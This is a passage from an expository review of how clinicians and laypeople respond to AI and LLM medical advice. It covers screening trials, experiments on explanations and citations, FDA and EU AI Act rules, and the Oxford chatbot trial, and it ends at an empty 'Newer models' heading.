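Interval cancers are the best available test of whether a screening method misses dangerous tumours. A method could find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones while missing fast-growing ones, which would then surface as interval cancers. This did not happen in the trial, where the rate with the software was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard for being no worse, but it does not show that the software-supported method was better on this measure. Fewer interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89) or large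 (38 against 48) with the software, but these differences could also be due to chance.

Radiologists using software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which surface between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers, then, would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Doctors would have found some of them at that screening, when the tumours were bigger. Others might never have harmed the woman. Finding such a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure how common overdiagnosis was or whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

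It also cannot show how radiologists will perform after years of working this way. Sánchez describes a warning from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without the software, their 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the software may not have caused the decline. A similar decline among mammogram readers would matter most for the low-scoring examinations, where only the single radiologist can notice that the software has missed something.

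### Why the experiments and the trial can both be right

In an experiment in Cologne, radiologists accepted most wrong suggestions, but in a trial in Sweden they found more cancers with software than without. These results are compatible because the experiment measured how radiologists respond when a suggestion is wrong, while the trial measured the total effect of all suggestions, right and wrong, and a new way of dividing the work.

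Readers' overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the software errs. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the inexperienced readers in Cologne would be right about 62% of the time. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong and they behaved in the same way, they would be right about 78% of the time, because they would have fewer wrong suggestions to follow.

For screening, though, a low overall error rate is not enough. In the Swedish trial, only about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next round. Software that gave every woman the all-clear would be right more than 99% of the time but miss every cancer. Screening software should therefore be judged by how many cancers it misses and how much it helps readers with the rest.

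Software can help readers find more cancers overall even if they become much worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers working alone find 71 of 100 cancers. The software marks 90 of the 100, and with the marks, readers find 80% of those, or 72. They find 39% of the ten that the software misses, as in the British eye-tracking experiment, which adds about four. The total is now about 76 instead of 71. If the software had missed 30 of the 100, readers with the same detection rates would have found about 68, fewer than they found alone.

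Experiments may exaggerate the harm done by each wrong suggestion, because planted errors can fall on easy images that the reader would otherwise have judged correctly. In Küper's study, the researchers chose the pictures with wrong advice at random, regardless of difficulty, and the researchers in Cologne also planted the errors. Real software probably errs more often on images that radiologists also find hard. If a reader would have missed a faint tumour anyway, the software's miss does no additional harm.

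A second reader who looks independently can correct a colleague's mistake, and the Cologne readers had no such colleague. But in Sweden the second reader saw only the examinations that the software rated most suspicious. For those examinations, a second opinion could prevent a needless recall or stop one radiologist from dismissing a real tumour. If the software gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the examination instead of the usual two. Sorting the examinations thus removed a safeguard against the error that the eye-tracking study found most harmful. The interval-cancer figures suggest that this did no overall harm with this software and these readers, but a less accurate program in the same workflow could well do harm.

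The form of the advice may have helped too. The Cologne system proposed a category, which a reader could check only by classifying the mammogram herself, whereas she can quickly inspect a spot marked on an image. Sánchez suggests that software succeeds in tasks such as mammography and colonoscopy because its marks are easy to check. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, marking suspicious growths during colonoscopy raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. He presents this explanation as a hypothesis, because no trial has directly compared the two forms of advice. It also applies only to what the software marks, since a reader has no mark to inspect when the software misses a tumour.

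### Do people with software beat the better of the two?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with software did better than people alone. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, person or software, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

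People and software together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the software, but worse than the software alone when the software was more accurate. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. The combination also did worse when people had to choose between options than when they created something, such as a text or an image. Showing an explanation or the software's confidence made no significant difference on average.

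The dermatologists fit this pattern closely. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65% after they received advice that was right 79% of the time. Dratsch's inexperienced readers also fit it. They were right in about 62% of cases when the suggestions they saw were right 70% of the time. These calculations don't establish that a hospital should let software decide alone, because the researchers had fixed the accuracy of the advice in both experiments, and real software can fail in a new hospital, as the Leeds program did.

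The Swedish MASAI trial compared radiologists using software with two radiologists reading without it, which is the choice a screening programme faces. It had no group in which software read the mammograms alone, so it cannot show whether the combination did better than both radiologists alone and software alone.

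## Written reasons and citations for treatment advice

A heatmap marks the areas that influenced the software's output, but the doctor has to guess why they mattered. An LLM can write out a reason for its advice or quote a guideline, which ought to make its mistakes easier to spot. However, MYCIN displayed the rule that had actually produced its conclusion, while an LLM generates its reasons as text, just as it generates its advice. It can argue as fluently for the wrong drug as for the right one. Recent experiments with medical students, dermatologists and radiologists measured how readers respond to such arguments.

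### Prescribing with and without reasons

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 prescribing cases, drawn at random from a bank of 817 Chinese examination questions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was correct. The advice came from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. It chose the right drug in 73.4% of the 817 cases. The students were right 61.7% of the time on ten warm-up questions from the same bank.

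For each case, the students first divided 100 points among the five drugs by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then predicted how much the advice would sharpen their opinion, read the advice, and divided the points again. The closer their points came to the truth, the more they earned. A card draw decided which of four kinds of advice a student received. Half the students saw GPT-4o's reasons. In both halves, some saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the two most likely drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%.

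The table shows how many of the 100 points students gave, on average, to the right drug after reading the advice. Khanna and colleagues call this "accuracy", though it measures how strongly students believed in the right drug, not the share of correct prescriptions.

| | Right advice, no reasons | Right advice, reasons | Wrong advice, no reasons | Wrong advice, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0 | 95.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
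| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7 | 91.7 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| All students | 87.4 | 93.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Written reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The advice was right in nearly three-quarters of the cases, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall. These figures come from the December 2025 version. An undated version, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points, a loss of 4.6 and an overall gain of 3.2. The December figures are more consistent, because a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6 would produce an overall gain of only about 1.9.

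The students' first answers allow an estimate of something close to uptake and resistance. Students who had first favoured a wrong drug gave the right one 74.6 points after correct advice without reasons, and 88.4 with reasons. Students who had first favoured the right drug left 35.7 points on it after wrong advice without reasons, and 21.3 with reasons. With reasons, uptake was therefore about 14 points higher and resistance about 14 points lower. An explanation that raises uptake and lowers resistance equally helps overall if the system is more accurate than its user, as GPT-4o was. The published averages imply that GPT-4o was right and the student wrong in 27 to 30 of every 100 cases, and the reverse in 8 or 9, so the reasons could help in more than three times as many cases as they could harm.

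Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to make students more careful, but they conclude that the opposite happened, because after wrong advice reasons lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and only 3.1 with a single drug. The standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1, so the difference could easily be chance. Even with reasons, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug 11.6 points after wrong advice, slightly more than students who saw a single drug without reasons. Probabilities presumably helped partly because the screen showed a second drug, which was sometimes the right one. Over all cases, accuracy was highest for a single drug with reasons, at 72.1%, compared with 70.4% for probabilities with reasons.

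### Why wrong advice came with convincing reasons

An LLM bases its reasons on the case and its own answer, without access to the correct answer. Khanna and colleagues therefore argue that its reasons for a wrong drug will, on average, be as convincing as those for a right one. Readers still take a good argument as a sign that the advice is correct. This is sensible with a human colleague, who tends to hesitate when unsure.

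In their model, a student's belief in the recommended drug after reading the advice is

*p* × *a* × *w* ÷ [*p* × *a* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) ÷ 4]

Here *p* is her initial belief in that drug and *a* is the system's accuracy. The 4 is the number of other drugs, and the model divides the system's errors equally among them. The weight *w* is 1 without reasons and grows with how convincing she finds them. Suppose she first gives the drug a 30% chance and the system is right 73% of the time. Without reasons, her belief should rise to 82%. If the reasons double the weight, it rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the drug is right or wrong, so convincing reasons help only when it is right and do harm when it is wrong.

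The model assumes that good and bad reasons are of equal quality. The experiment measured how students responded to the reasons, not how convincing they were. One of the printed cases shows why the reasons are hard to judge. A 68-year-old man has had a heart attack and has very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. GPT-4o gave a 70% chance to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate, which acts mainly on triglycerides. It compared each blood value with its target and argued that statins should come first. A student can easily check the blood values against the case, but she needs the medical knowledge that the question was testing to judge whether triglycerides this high should change the order of treatment.

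*Fool Me Once?* (2024) supports part of this account. 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with software whose diagnoses and explanations could each be wrong. Explanations helped when sound ones came with right diagnoses and poor ones with wrong diagnoses, so readers do react to bad reasoning. But a sound explanation for a wrong diagnosis misled people into agreeing with the diagnosis.

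Two other findings that Khanna and colleagues cite support their account less than they appear to. They calculate that students treated correct advice with reasons as if the system were 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above its actual accuracy. But students who saw no reasons treated correct advice as if the system were 83.9% accurate, so the reasons account for only about four of those points. They also report that students changed their opinions more after wrong advice than after correct advice, and that reasons widened the gap. They interpret this as a loss of discernment, but correct advice more often agrees with what the student already thinks, which leaves her little to change.

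The effect on confidence is more worrying, because a doctor who is more confident in the wrong drug is less likely to ask a colleague or order another test. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0.2, for a student who gives all five drugs equal points, to 1, for one who puts every point on a single drug. After wrong advice, average confidence was 0.840 without reasons and 0.886 with them.

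It is unclear how far these findings apply to practising doctors. Khanna and colleagues think that busy physicians would be more easily misled than their students. But *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced primary care physicians benefited from LLM explanations whether the advice was right or wrong, although laypeople did not. Beginners may be worse off than the students in Wuhan. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomized 111 novice medical students and found that misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none.

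### Would it be better to show reasons only to some users?

Khanna and colleagues want regulators to stop requiring explanations in every case. They estimate that showing reasons to all doctors would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and showing them only to less able doctors $2.59 billion, or 43% more. The estimates assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. They also assume that a one-point change in belief means one error more or fewer per 100 cases, and that doctors treating patients respond to reasons as students do in an examination.

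The published sums do not follow from these assumptions. A 3.3-point gain across 500 million diagnoses would prevent 16.5 million errors. At $11,000 per error, that comes to $181.5 billion, a hundred times the published figure. The mistake does not affect the 43% claim, because it applies equally to every policy.

Showing reasons only to the less able half of the students would produce a smaller average gain than showing them to everyone. The estimated gain of 4.7 points under this selective policy is the average for that half alone. The other half would see no reasons and gain nothing, so the average across all students is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 points when everyone sees reasons. Khanna and colleagues also propose showing reasons only when the model is confident. The gain there is 4.4 points in 52% of cases, or about 2.3 points overall. GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of its confident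 answers, hardly more than its usual 73.4%, so its confidence does little to predict when its reasons will mislead.

By the experiment's figures, showing reasons to everyone was better than either selective policy. With effects of this size, reasons improve average accuracy whenever the advice is right more than 44% of the time. At GPT-4o's accuracy, reasons would do net harm only if the errors they caused were at least three and a half times as serious as those they prevented. That is possible for some drugs, but the experiment did not measure how serious the errors were.

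Written reasons may still harm some users. Students who were more able than average but unsure of their answers lost 12.4 points when the advice was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right. Their net loss was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. Khanna and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, and it needs a study of its own. If the result holds up, it would be a good reason to withhold written arguments from some competent doctors, though a hospital would first have to identify them.

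### Dermatologists and their citations

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because it leads to a text that the LLM did not write. Chanda and colleagues built a dermatology assistant called CORA to test how doctors use citations. For each question, CORA searched European treatment guidelines and a standard textbook. If it rated the passages it found as insufficient, it searched again, up to twice. It then gave the ten best passages to an LLM, with instructions to answer only from them and to list the ones it used. The study with doctors used Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a hospital can run on its own computers.

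The 46 doctors, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They took up correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad. CORA alone did better than the doctors with its help, as the sizes of the groups imply that it was right in 87.5% of the cases.

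The two rates differed greatly depending on whether the doctor thought that a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The figures for resistance rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals, from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But nobody assigned good and bad citations at random, so this association cannot show that citations caused doctors to give in. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the passage more generously. The researchers asked them to judge the passage regardless of whether they believed the answer, and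 repeated this above every rating, but that is hard to do. Doctors may also have been less sure of their first answers on the questions where wrong advice seemed well supported.

It was reasonable to give more weight to answers with supporting citations. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. When a doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the doctor saw support. The doctors ended with the right answer in 101 of those 144, so they would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer. Even where they saw no support, their caution caused more errors than it prevented, since they kept 23 right answers but rejected 33 correct suggestions.

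The citations did little, however, to help doctors recognise errors among the answers that seemed well supported. When doctors thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to that answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and gave up their own right answer in 65% of those where it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could have supported a wrong answer. They suggest that doctors often confused relevance with proof, since a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question. They think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. Among other remedies, they propose that the software indicate whether a source proves the answer or only deals with the same subject.

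The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that reconsidered the question without help, so it cannot show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations. Chanda and colleagues want a further experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and with no passages.

The test conditions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only questions for which it had found sufficient material, fewer than half of the original collection. When they applied the same filter to open-ended questions from recently published case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model answered only 62.2% correctly. Free-text questions are harder than multiple choice, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a doctor with an unusual patient would see wrong answers with citations more often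 than the doctors in the study did.

### Which format helped radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no help. The others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

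| Advice | Advice right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Radiologists agreed with the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without help. Its accuracy was 7.2 points higher than that of the group given only the diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than that of the group given the list. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying text was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did badly because five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop looking for others.

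The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the LLM's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice just as often. The reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice, even when the reasoning was faulty. They agreed with 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with incorrect reasoning and 90.8% of those that came with correct reasoning. Perhaps they paid little attention to the steps, or already knew the diagnosis. They recorded no answer before seeing the advice, so the figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

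Part of the benefit came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and the step-by-step group received the most accurate advice. That group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice. But Spitzer and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis only, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This check excludes many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference, so it does not prove that the format is useless. A hospital could reasonably choose step-by-step reasoning over a list of five, but should not count on it to expose errors. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases,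 which is too few to show whether the reasoning helps users notice errors.

### What American and European law requires

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the advice helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support that meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated 29 January 2026 that it still listed as final in September. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and make recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must also be to let her "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it for a decision about a patient.

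Software that fails any of these conditions is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software that read scans for Spitzer's radiologists would be a device however clear its explanations were, as would the programs that read chest X-rays and mammograms. CORA and the prescribing adviser in Wuhan work with text, so whether software of this kind counts as a device could depend on the fourth condition.

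The fourth condition covers more than the reasons for a particular recommendation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and explaining in plain language how its developers built and validated the algorithm. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the FDA also recommends including relevant information about the patient and identifying what information the software lacks. The FDA also considers whether the clinician has time to review this material. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition, but that the FDA has not said which decisions are time-critical.

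Under the statute, the condition is meant to ensure that the professional makes the decision, with the program's advice as only one of her grounds. The FDA revised the guidance in 2026 for a different reason. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They add that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one change was to state more explicitly that software may give a single recommendation. The radiologists' poor results with lists of five do not count against that change.

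The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as hospitals, to understand the output and act on it properly. The developer must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it, and they must remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias".

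Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices out of this second group, so these devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the existing device regulations.

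### How far the experiments bear on these rules

Khanna and colleagues present their results as evidence against both the American and the European rules, which they describe as mandates for explanation. But Article 13 does not require a written argument for each recommendation, and the American condition applies only to developers who want the exemption. Their students had also been told that the advice was more than 70% accurate and could be wrong, which is some of the information that the European articles call for. But students who had first favoured the right drug left barely a third of their points on it after wrong advice without reasons. Knowing the system's general accuracy evidently did not help them recognise which recommendation to doubt.

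None of the experiments tested the kind of information about patients and validation that the FDA recommends. If a doctor knows that developers tested a program only on adults, she can reject its advice for a child without finding a fault in its argument. This might work better than judging each argument on its merits, but it would not help with errors in its advice about the patients it was designed for.

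The experiments also limited how independently the dermatologists could review the advice. They saw only passages that CORA had selected, without the titles of the guidelines or textbook they came from, and the researchers asked them not to consult anything else. A doctor in a clinic could open the full guideline, examine the patient again or telephone a colleague. She might catch more errors than the participants did if she had enough time, but when the clinic is busy she may not even read the citation.

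Explanations have uses besides preventing mistakes when a decision is made. Khanna and colleagues accept that explanations help with audits, appeals and detecting bias. An investigator who examines a death months later can compare the program's reasons with the full record. An experiment on examination questions does not measure how valuable that is.

The experiments are most relevant to the assumption that users who can inspect the basis of advice can judge it. Khanna and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to show in randomized trials that explanations improve decisions. The proposal does not depend on their faulty cost estimates, and the mixed results from students, dermatologists and radiologists support it. The American condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, and Articles 13 and 14 concern its design and instructions. A developer could satisfy all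 three without measuring how often clinicians reject the software's wrong advice.

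## Members of the public advised by chatbots

Most people who ask a chatbot about a pain or a mole lack the training that let the students, dermatologists and radiologists check an LLM's reasons against what they had learned. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health-research organisation, in which one person in three used AI for advice on physical or mental health. These users have to decide which symptoms to mention and judge the answer, often without a doctor's help.

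### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use chatbots for medical advice. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. The scenarios described the participant as the patient ("You have a persistent headache…") and ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

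Participants chose the healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers. Participants had to name only one condition from that list for their answer on conditions to count as correct.

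The study randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots or none. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios directly, with the same two questions.

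| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who had a search engine, chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that they named one a little under half the time.

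The models' average of 95% for conditions also makes their advice look better than it was. Patients most need to know where to go, and the models alone were right about that only 56% of the time. All four groups of participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The scoring may explain part of the 60-point gap on conditions, since a longer list is more likely to include a right answer and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

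### Where the right answers were lost

During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. The average was about 69%, compared with 95% when the models had the whole scenario. That is a drop of about 26 percentage points in how often a model gave a correct suggestion that the user could accept. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

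To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine did not. MYCIN and the Leeds form prompted the doctor for the necessary findings, but a chatbot will usually answer even if the user leaves some out.

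Two participants given the same scenario, the bleed around the brain, consulted GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but the detail the second participant left out was important, because a sudden onset is the classic sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without an answer, the doctor would have been alarmed, because the other three symptoms together can mean meningitis. GPT-4o's advice to the second participant was therefore dangerous even on the incomplete description it received.

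Some of the models' errors had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. One chatbot recommended calling part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Other users managed to redirect a conversation after a mistake.

The larger loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants could hardly tell the good ones from the bad. Two of them seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".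 Another used a better method, holding back some symptoms to check whether the chatbot's diagnosis would fit them.

The control group's advantage may have a similar cause. A web page about headaches lists the warning signs, so a reader can learn that it matters how quickly the headache began. A chatbot user who doesn't know this has no reason to mention it. The trial did not test this explanation.

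Developers often test medical chatbots without human users, but such tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than they did.

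The trial was a vignette study whose participants were paid £2.25 and had nothing at stake, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and can answer questions that the written scenario does not cover, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type clearly.

### Skin photographs: laypeople

In the Oxford trial, poor descriptions and poor judgement of the answers both harmed participants' decisions. Xu and colleagues removed the first problem by giving the software the same photographs the participants saw. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, 623 laypeople classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and the software was right on ten of the 12 for every participant.

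All participants saw the software's diagnosis and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar photographs, and some read reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V received the diagnosis, right or wrong, from a separate model and was instructed to explain it. The table shows the change in accuracy.

| Shown with the diagnosis | Software right | Software wrong | All photographs |
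|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Xu and colleagues print these figures with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 average to a gain of 7.7 over 12 photographs, which matches the published overall figure. The paper also describes the rise in average accuracy for all participants, from 69.7% to 75.8%, as 6.1%. That is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is almost 9%.

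Compared with the bare diagnosis, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the software was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other software, the reasons would raise average accuracy with any software that was right more than about 58% of the time. At 83%, they raise the average, although the differences in overall accuracy between the four formats were not statistically significant. The additional harm from wrong advice was only just significant (p = 0.035).

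The average also doesn't show which errors the software prevented. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. The software therefore helped mostly by preventing false alarms. A missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm, and outside an experiment far fewer than half of the moles that worry people are cancers.

One of the misleading explanations concerned an unusual but harmless mole that the software had classified as a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The participants had just learned to look for asymmetry as one of the signs of melanoma, and a mole like this one can look somewhat uneven. A layperson who checks the statement against the photograph may well find it true, but she lacks the experience to know how uneven a harmless mole can be. Zewe reports in *The benefits of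 medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

### Skin photographs: physicians

The same study included 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy barely changed when the advice was wrong. This fits Xu and colleagues' claim that the physicians were resilient, but not their claim that the physicians benefited even when the software was wrong.

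The physicians also had a much harder task. They had up to three attempts to name the disease in each photograph, and the possibilities included rare conditions. Without the software, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each of the 153 physicians saw two or three wrong suggestions. If those photographs were as hard as the rest, physicians would have been right at first and then seen wrong advice in only about 40 cases. That is too few to measure well how often they resisted wrong advice, especially when the cases are divided among four formats.

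The physicians' response to correct advice suggests that they were cautious about all the advice, as Küper's dermatologists were. The software was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first choice was right in only about 33% when they had its help. At least one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases, so they often seem to have added the software's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

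Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task is a fairer test of expertise. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they gave right answers only when the software was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students, a statistically significant difference. But a student who rejected the wrong advice and then gave a different wrong diagnosis would also count as deferential. Because the task was so hard, the measure partly reflects who knew the answer. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with.

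Adding written reasons to the software's diagnosis did not improve the physicians' own diagnoses. The physicians gained 17.7 points with the reasons and 25.8 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which could help them decide when to refer a patient. But when physicians read the software's answer and reasons before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher than when they decided first.

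### What expertise contributes

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the laypeople's results well. The evidence that physicians' knowledge protects them is weaker, because the physicians and laypeople did different tasks and the comparison with students is imperfect.

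Xu's study can only show the value of recognising a wrong answer, since nobody had to describe anything to the software. The Oxford trial shows that laypeople's descriptions were often inadequate, but it did not include doctors using the same chatbots for comparison. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* comes closer to such a comparison. It randomized 68 students, and those with an LLM put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of answers, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the LLM got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did. Some medical training may therefore be enough to get a good answer from a chatbot and accept it. However, the result does not separate these two skills, and the cases differed from those in the Oxford trial.

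Knowing what to tell the system matters for professionals too. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology? (2026)* tested models on real consultations and found that notes from the referring clinician made the models' diagnoses more accurate. When the notes were incomplete or misleading, however, the models often relied on them too heavily. A user with a mistaken theory can therefore receive a diagnosis that repeats it, and may find it hard to recognise the error. Expertise probably helps users both to describe the case and to judge the advice, but measuring how much each contributes would require an experiment in which doctors and laypeople used the same chatbot for the same patients.

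### Newer models

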